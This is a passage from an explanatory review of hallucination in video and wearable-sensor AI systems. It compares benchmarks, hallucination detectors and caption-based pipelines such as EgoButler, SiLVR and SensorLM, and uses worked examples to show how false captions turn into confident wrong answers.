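In one example, from a crime drama about a father and son, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right option, but in its reasoning it cited police sirens and a place where someone had dumped a body, neither of which is in the video. The model has 235 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the systems that Gong and colleagues tested.

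Wei and colleagues conclude that the model ignored the video and recalled the plot of the original television drama from its training data. They had excluded videos from before 2024 to prevent this. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not show that a summary of the plot mentions the sirens or the body. The model may have written what crime dramas usually contain. For a dystopian film, the same model again chose the right option and invented its evidence, and the researchers attribute this to science fiction clichés.

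An episode guide might seem to confirm a detail the model recalled from the series, even if that detail is wrong for the clip, but it would probably not confirm a cliché. Home recordings have no published plot summaries for a model to recall, so only the error of filling in a cliché carries over to them.

On the reasoning questions, Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right option 55.1% of the time, but its evidence scored 8.5 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right option 73.1% of the time, and its evidence scored 35.2. Wei and colleagues left smaller models out of this comparison because those models' evidence scores were close to zero.

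A score of 8.5 does not mean that the model invented over 90% of its evidence. Half of the score depends on timing, and for each cited stretch the researchers multiply two factors:

timing score = (shorter length / longer length) × closeness of the two midpoints.

The lengths are those of the cited stretch and the correct one. A citation eight times as long as the correct stretch can therefore score at most 0.125, however well centred, although spans that wide barely reduced accuracy in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The other half of the score rates whether the cited content matches, and it is zero if the citation misses the correct stretch entirely. The score thus does not separate invented evidence from real evidence that the model placed at the wrong time.

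Models can also answer wrongly when they cite good evidence. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited real moments with accurate times, but it overlooked that the question asked only about a dispute at dinner, and it chose the wrong option. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that it lacked enough information and then answered anyway.

### Whether software can catch the errors

If neither a right answer nor a cited moment proves that the video supports an answer, an automatic detector could check each answer before anyone relies on it. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) tested such detectors in September 2026 with VidHalLoc, a benchmark of 2,000 items. Each item has a true answer and a false one that differs in a single detail. As in ELV-Halluc, a detector passes an item only if it judges both answers correctly, so random guessing would pass 25%. The table shows results,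 in per cent, for the four dedicated detectors and the three general models used as detectors.

| Method | Accepts the true answer | Rejects the false answer | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.3 | 84.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 92.8 | 79.5 |
| FIFA | 44.3 | 88.9 | 34.6 |
| Owl-Con | 67.5 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| PAC-S | 47.8 | 56.9 | 7.3 |
| EMScore | 66.6 | 37.1 | 6.5 |

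PAC-S and EMScore score far below chance. Both convert the text and the video into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Altering one detail in a sentence hardly changes its numbers, so the true and false versions usually get the same verdict. FIFA splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one. This makes it good at rejecting false answers, but it also rejects more than half of the true ones.

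The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false. At the rates in the table, FIFA would flag 89 of them along with about 500 true answers, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct. Gemini-3-Flash would flag 85 false answers and 16 true ones, so 84% of its warnings would be correct. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, is the better detector here, though it would still miss 15 false answers.

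Even the general models were weaker on movement and time than on objects. Gemini-3-Flash passed 55.8% of the items about actions in video descriptions and 58.6% of the questions about camera movement. PAC-S and EMScore passed none of the descriptions in which the false version reversed the order of events.

The VidHalLoc clips average about 50 to 60 seconds, and the researchers note that longer recordings remain untested. At one frame a second, the input to Gemini-3-Flash covered most of what happened in each clip. A detector that samples a 26-minute video as sparsely as the model it is checking would often miss the same evidence as the model.

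Gong and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved Dr.V's checking agent from its own benchmark to the longer videos of CG-Bench. The agent reported hallucinations in nearly all of 4,884 answers, whichever system had produced them. Supplying the correct span instead of a random one raised accuracy by about 17 points but hardly changed the agent's score. The SAH ratio had also been meaningless for two of these systems.

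The researchers suspect that the answers made too many claims and the agent received too few frames. Each additional claim gives a checker another chance to reject a correct answer. If a checker wrongly flags 20% of true claims, and one flag fails the whole answer, then an answer with two true claims passes 64% of the time (0.8²), but one with ten passes only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Gong and colleagues propose testing any detector before using it on new material. Developers can have a system answer the same questions with the correct span and with a random one, then compare the detector's scores. If accuracy is much higher with the correct span but the detector's score stays about the same, the score doesn't measure reliability on that material. To run the test, developers would have to collect recordings that resemble what their users will upload and mark the evidence in them.

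## Describing the recording in text before answering

FALCONEye uses text descriptions only to find the right part of a video. Other systems keep such descriptions and use them to answer every later question, so the text largely replaces the recording. A written account of an hour of video takes between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of tokens, while the video itself takes about a million. But the answering model then relies on a description that may contain errors or leave out details it needs.

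### A week in captions

For *EgoLife*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the week of video that EgoMemReason's questions were later based on. Six volunteers shared a house while preparing an Earth Day party and wore camera glasses for about eight hours a day. The researchers also built EgoButler, a system that answers questions about the week.

EgoButler has two parts, EgoGPT and EgoRAG. EgoGPT, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters, writes a caption for every 30 seconds of video, using picture and sound. EgoRAG stores the captions, and a language model condenses them into a summary of each hour and each day. When someone asks a question, EgoRAG uses the summaries to choose a day and then an hour. Within that hour it picks the three clips that best match the question, and a model answers from what EgoRAG retrieved.

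The researchers tested EgoButler on 500 multiple-choice questions about one participant's week. The table shows accuracy (%) by how long before the question the evidence appeared.

| System | Under 2 hours | 2–6 hours | 6–24 hours | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, half an hour of video at a time | 27.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 18.4 |
| EgoGPT alone, half an hour at a time | 28.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 25.0 |
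| EgoGPT with EgoRAG | 27.2 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 35.4 |

On questions that reached back more than a day, EgoButler scored 35.4%, ten points more than EgoGPT alone and 17 more than Gemini. But the other two systems received only half an hour of video at a time, so they usually had no access to the evidence. The comparison therefore shows that searching the whole week helps, but not that text is a better source than video. On questions that reached back less than two hours, where search was least useful, EgoButler did no better than EgoGPT alone.

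A second test is more informative about the captions because Yang and colleagues kept the answering model the same and changed the text in EgoRAG's store.

| Text in the store | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EgoGPT's captions, from sound only | 28.1% |
| EgoGPT's captions, from picture only | 33.6% |
| EgoGPT's captions, from both | 36.0% |
| Transcripts of speech | 29.6% |
| Short notes that people dictated while watching | 31.5% |
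| Detailed captions that people had checked | 45.5% |

Better captions helped, but the checked captions' 9.5-point lead over EgoGPT's own is probably inflated. GPT-4o had drafted the benchmark's candidate questions from the checked captions, so a store built from them was especially likely to contain the answers. Even with the checked captions, the system got more than half of the questions wrong. Many of its errors must therefore have come from failing to find the right caption or misinterpreting it, which better captioning alone would not fix.

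### The person in the blue shirt

Captions have to name people if they are to be used to answer questions about who did what. One version of EgoGPT was trained on the first day of the recordings so that it could recognise the participants. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 33.6% on questions about relationships, and from 33.1% to 36.0% overall. Some of that gain may have come from learning about the house and its routines rather than the participants' faces.

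In training, the model also learned to identify people by their clothes. If someone wore a blue shirt on the first day, EgoGPT might give that person's name to someone else wearing blue later in the week. This misattribution is hard to detect in a text record, because a caption that reads "Tom opens the fridge" instead of "a person in a blue shirt opens the fridge" doesn't show that the name was inferred from a shirt or that the person's identity is still in question.

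EgoGPT also had trouble with laughter and emotion, which Yang and colleagues link to its training on speech recognition. EgoRAG searches only once and fails to answer if it finds no supporting evidence. The researchers consider this a weakness, but someone asking about medicine may be better off with no answer than with a guess.

### How a false caption becomes a fact

Recording eight hours a day for a week produces 56 hours of footage, or 6,720 captions if each covers 30 seconds. (The researchers kept about 44 hours per person.) If 2% of the captions contain a false statement, the store holds about 134 false captions. The 2% is an assumption and is probably too low, since every summary of the 25-second crash animations contained at least seven mistakes.

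An hourly summary draws on 120 captions. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 120 is false is

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 91%.

A day has 960 captions, about 19 of them false. Summaries leave out most of what the captions contain, so many errors disappear, but a summary is most likely to keep whatever seems important, such as somebody taking medicine.

Suppose EgoButler had recorded the kitchen, and the captioner had mislabeled Tom as Lena. The caption reads "Lena takes a tablet from the windowsill." The hourly summary becomes "Lena cooked and took her medicine", and the daily one "Lena took her medicine in the evening." When a relative asks, the search finds the caption, and the model answers "Yes, at 19:12." Every stage after captioning has reproduced its input correctly, so a checker that compares the answer with the stored text would miss the error. The exact time also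 makes the answer more convincing.

Searching can also concentrate errors. Suppose the week's store has seven true captions of Lena taking a tablet, and five of the 134 false captions also describe her taking one. A search for her tablets returns these 12 captions, of which 42% are false, compared with 2% of the whole store. If Lena takes no tablets, every caption the search finds is false. False captions are therefore most likely to affect questions about rare events, which people often use recordings to answer.

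A model that works from raw video can make the same mistake about Tom, but it may receive different frames for the next question and get that one right. With a stored caption, every later answer relies on the same reading. This can also be an advantage, because a user can fix all the later answers by correcting the caption once, provided the system also rewrites its summaries.

### Details that captions lose

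The captioner has to choose which details to include before anyone asks a question. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of captions for 100 clips of the EgoLife video. The original annotations averaged 10.8 words and 1.4 objects per clip, while GPT-5's captions for EgoMemReason averaged 190.7 words and 10.2 objects.

At the longer length, captions for 56 hours would take about 1.3 million words, or roughly 1.7 million tokens. That is about 1/35 of the tokens the video would take at Google's 2025 tokenization rates, but it still exceeds a million-token context. A system with captions this detailed must therefore also search or summarize them, and either step can lose more information.

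Longer captions would still miss many details. Few captioners would record which hand Tom used, whether a vest was claret or burgundy, or how a voice sounded. Text also makes it hard to tell whether two mentions refer to the same thing. If Monday's caption and Thursday's both mention "a white bowl", the reader cannot tell whether the house has one white bowl or two.

This may help explain the results on EgoMemReason's counting questions. SiLVR, which answers from captions and transcripts, got 14% of them right, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing. Molmo2-8B, a model trained to point at and follow objects in the picture, got 50%.

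Absence is another problem. If no caption mentions a tablet, perhaps nobody took one, or perhaps the captioner didn't think it worth mentioning.

Summaries of sensor data lose brief events in a more predictable way. The ten-second spike in heart rate that raised a one-minute average from 70 to 80 raises an hourly average only to 70.2 and a daily one to 70.01. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that hourly and daily summaries are steadier and suffer less from missing data, but weaken or hide short events. In the student audit, models given only daily summaries still claimed more than the data supported.

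### When an accurate description helps

The clearest evidence in favour of text comes from simulated robots. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn household instructions into goals for a robot. They edited the instructions to mention objects that were not in the room, such as a refrigerator in a task about washing clothes, and measured how many of these objects appeared in the model's plan. They described the room with an image, with text, or with both. The table gives the percentage of missing objects that the plans included.

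| Model | Image | Text | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| LLaMA-11B-Vision | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

All three models invented fewer objects when given text than when given an image, and the fewest when given both. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the last result to the models checking one source against the other, but they did not test that explanation separately.

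The text in this experiment, however, was a structured list of the room's objects and their states rather than a caption, with none of the mistakes a captioner might make. The advantage of 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points for text over images is therefore closer to what a perfect description would bring than to what EgoGPT's captions would. The models still invented objects when they had only this accurate list, including 30% to 41% of the missing ones. The test was also small and used single scenes rather than recordings.

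### Turning sensor readings into words

The case for a description step seems stronger with sensor data, because general language models do badly with long tables of numbers. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) worked with 26 measurements a minute from Fitbit and Pixel watches, which add up to 37,440 numbers a day and take more than 200,000 tokens as text. They gave Gemini 2.0 and Gemma-3-27B shortened tables of such data and asked which of 20 activities the wearer had done. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.51 and Gemma-3-27B scored 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

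To train a better model, the researchers wrote software that describes each day at three levels:

- Statistical captions give the average, highest and lowest values of a measurement, and how much it varied.
- Structural captions describe its course over the day, such as a steady rise or a sudden spike.
- Semantic captions name activities, periods of sleep and moods that the wearer had logged, with their times.

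The software fills in sentence templates from calculations and existing records, so it doesn't invent details the way a language model might. An activity label or a calculated trend can still be wrong.

SensorLM learned from nearly 60 million hours of data paired with these captions. It scored 0.71 on the activity test with semantic captions alone and 0.84 with structural captions added. Adding statistical captions as well lowered the score to 0.66, even though they were accurate, probably because a day's averages barely reflect a half-hour run.

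SensorLM was trained on these captions, but it identifies activities from the sensor readings themselves, so its success doesn't show that a model should answer from captions. It can also write captions, and one of the published examples gets some details wrong.

Siam, Showmik and colleagues (2025) used a true description step in *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition*. A phone's motion sensors produce 1,800 numbers in each of the study's short windows, too many for a small model when written out as text. The researchers replaced them with averages, ranges and measures of rhythm. Walking and running both produce a regular rhythm, for example, but running produces a wider range of readings.

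Given only these features and no special training, Llama-3-8B scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on three datasets with six or seven activities each. After training, it scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on people whose data it had not seen. A random forest, a much simpler classifier, scored between 0.58 and 0.67 on the same people.

These scores and the near-chance results for Gemini and Gemma do not establish that features work better than raw numbers, because the tasks differed. One study asked about 20 activities in a day of minute-by-minute readings, and the other about six or seven in short bursts of detailed motion. Siam and colleagues also did not test the same model on the raw signals. They report that small models still made up reasoning about the activity, even with a compact input.

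### Captions and raw video compared

*SiLVR* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the video entirely with text. One model captions short clips, speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answers from the captions and transcript. If the text is too long, SiLVR doubles the length of the clips and captions them again until the text fits.

That works well for a film but less well for a week of recording. Suppose the answering model can take at most 1,000 captions and the clips start at eight seconds. Fifty-six hours would need 25,200 captions, so the software would have to double the clip length five times, to more than four minutes. Tom's ten seconds would then be a small part of the clip that a single caption describes.

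SiLVR scored 51.8% on CG-Bench, compared with 45.3% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 44.9% for GPT-4o. On the long videos in Video-MME it scored 77.7%, compared with 77.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results show that a system can do well on long videos from text alone, but the use of text may not explain the higher scores. The systems also used different models to answer, and SiLVR's model, DeepSeek-R1, is a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o.

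The comparison on EgoLife's questions is weaker still. SiLVR scored 42.0%, compared with published scores of 36.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 36.2% for GPT-4o. Those two scores match the ones in *EgoLife*, where Gemini and GPT-4o wrote the captions for EgoButler. So SiLVR was apparently compared only with another system that relies on captions, not with one that uses raw video.

Another of SiLVR's tests keeps the description step the same and changes only the model that reads the text. On questions about lectures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 17 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. On EgoLife's questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.0% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.2%. Much of a lecture's content is spoken, so the transcript contains much of what a model needs to reason about the questions. In a recording of daily life, the information needed to answer may be in neither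 the captions nor the transcript, and reasoning cannot recover it.

Two experiments make a fairer comparison because each uses a single answering model. GPT-5.4 did worse with LEDGER's written record than with 48 frames, as described earlier. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen-3-VL-8B the video frames and then added captions, a transcript or both. The table gives its percentage accuracy on EgoMemReason.

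| Input | Objects | Events | Habits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 31.5 | 22.0 | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| Frames and transcript | 29.0 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Frames and captions | 29.5 | 21.0 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Frames and both | 31.5 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 29.2 |

The overall differences amount to two questions out of 500. Text seemed to help with questions about habits, perhaps because people talk about their routines, and captions seemed to make it harder to order and link events. Wang and colleagues suggest that captions break a continuous day into fragments. But the gain on habits is five questions and the largest loss on events is six, so both could be due to chance.

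Adding text to an image did help in the robot experiment. One likely reason is that the robot's list was short, complete and correct, while a week of captions is long and mostly irrelevant to any one question. Qwen-3-VL-8B is also a small model, and a larger one might make better use of the extra text.

SiLVR scored 22.4% on EgoMemReason, compared with 39.6% for Gemini-3-Flash working from frames. Wang and colleagues sorted both systems' failures into categories by hand. Multiplying each category's share of a system's failures by that system's overall error rate gives the following estimates of wrong answers per 100 questions.

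| Cause of the error | Gemini-3-Flash, from frames | SiLVR, from text |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or did not retrieve the evidence | 19 | 27 |
| Misread what was in the video | 17 | 23 |
| Drew the wrong conclusion | 19 | 25 |
| Reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option | 5 | 2 |

The two systems use different models, so text isn't necessarily the cause of SiLVR's higher totals. The proportions are strikingly similar, and moving the problem into text did not remove any one kind of error. Misreadings still occurred when the captioner wrote the record, before anyone had asked a question.

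### Noise and thresholds

Sensor signals add a further difficulty because the readings jump when a watch shifts on the wrist or loses contact with the skin. Cai and colleagues warn that systems which reason about such data through text "may exhibit instability". The warning is one cautious clause in a position paper, not an experimental result. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models that forecast series of numbers, which is a different task from explaining somebody's day.

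Describing a recording in text could plausibly make a model's answers unstable. Software that writes "heart rate rose" needs a threshold for what counts as a rise. If the threshold is five beats per minute, a change of 4.9 becomes "steady" and a change of 5.1 becomes "rose". A tiny sensor error can therefore change the description, and a model that has only the description can't tell how close the change was to the threshold. Including the number with the word would largely solve this. Researchers could test for instability by adding small amounts of noise to real recordings and counting how often the final answers change.

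### What a good description should contain

Most of these failures come from information that the description threw away without showing that it had done so. For Tom's visit, a more careful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 19:12:10 to 19:12:20 |
| Picture | A man takes something small from a bottle on the windowsill and raises his hand to his mouth |
| Person | Probably Tom; his face is visible in two frames |
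| Sound | Two voices quarrelling, from the radio |
| Not recorded | The camera was blocked from 19:12:20 to 19:12:50 |
| Inference | He may have swallowed a tablet |
| Source | Link to the original clip |

The entry lets a later model answer that a man, probably Tom, seems to have taken a tablet. It also prevents several of the errors from earlier cases. The radio label keeps the model from attributing the quarrel to Lena and Tom, and the gap is a reason not to conclude that nothing else happened. Siri Recap, by contrast, has no speaker labels and no way to return to the audio.

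Captioning picture and sound separately has a similar purpose. A combined caption such as "music plays while she cooks" doesn't show whether the captioner detected music or inferred it from a radio on the shelf. *EgoAVU* captions them separately, but this was only one part of that work, so the drop in invented sounds after retraining can't be attributed to the separate captions alone.

Researchers have tested some of these features much more than others:

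| Feature | Closest test | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | EgoButler searches by day and hour | The search helps, but there is no comparison without time stamps |
| Names of people | EgoGPT with and without training on the participants | A gain of 2.9 points, along with the blue-shirt errors |
| Labels for radios, televisions and other sources | None | Unknown |
| Statements of what is missing | HEAL's corrections | A large drop in invented objects |
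| Observation separate from inference | Zhu and colleagues proposed it for phone and watch data | They did not test it |
| A way back to the recording | FALCONEye finds clips through text, then answers from video | Far more accurate than giving the model the whole video |

The HEAL result comes from a follow-up in which Chakraborty and colleagues asked three models to correct their plans. The first plans contained 61% to 81% of the objects that the researchers had added to the instructions. After a general reminder that the plan did not match the scene, the plans still contained 46% to 65% of them. When the reminder named the missing objects, the plans contained 0% to 5%.

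This suggests that stating "there is no refrigerator in the room" works much better than leaving the refrigerator off a list. But the researchers already knew which objects were missing, and a captioner cannot list everything a kitchen doesn't contain. The correction also worked less well when the room had none of the objects the task needed, and the plans still included 25% to 42% of them.

The last row of the table has the most support, though FALCONEye's result doesn't separate the benefit of returning to the video from the benefit of searching. A direct test would use the same search and answering model, and compare answers from the retrieved captions with answers from the clips they describe. With the clip, the model could detect that the man at the windowsill is not Lena. Returning to the video would not help if a bad caption had kept the search from finding the clip, and it requires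 someone to store the recording, which carries the privacy risks Apple was trying to avoid.
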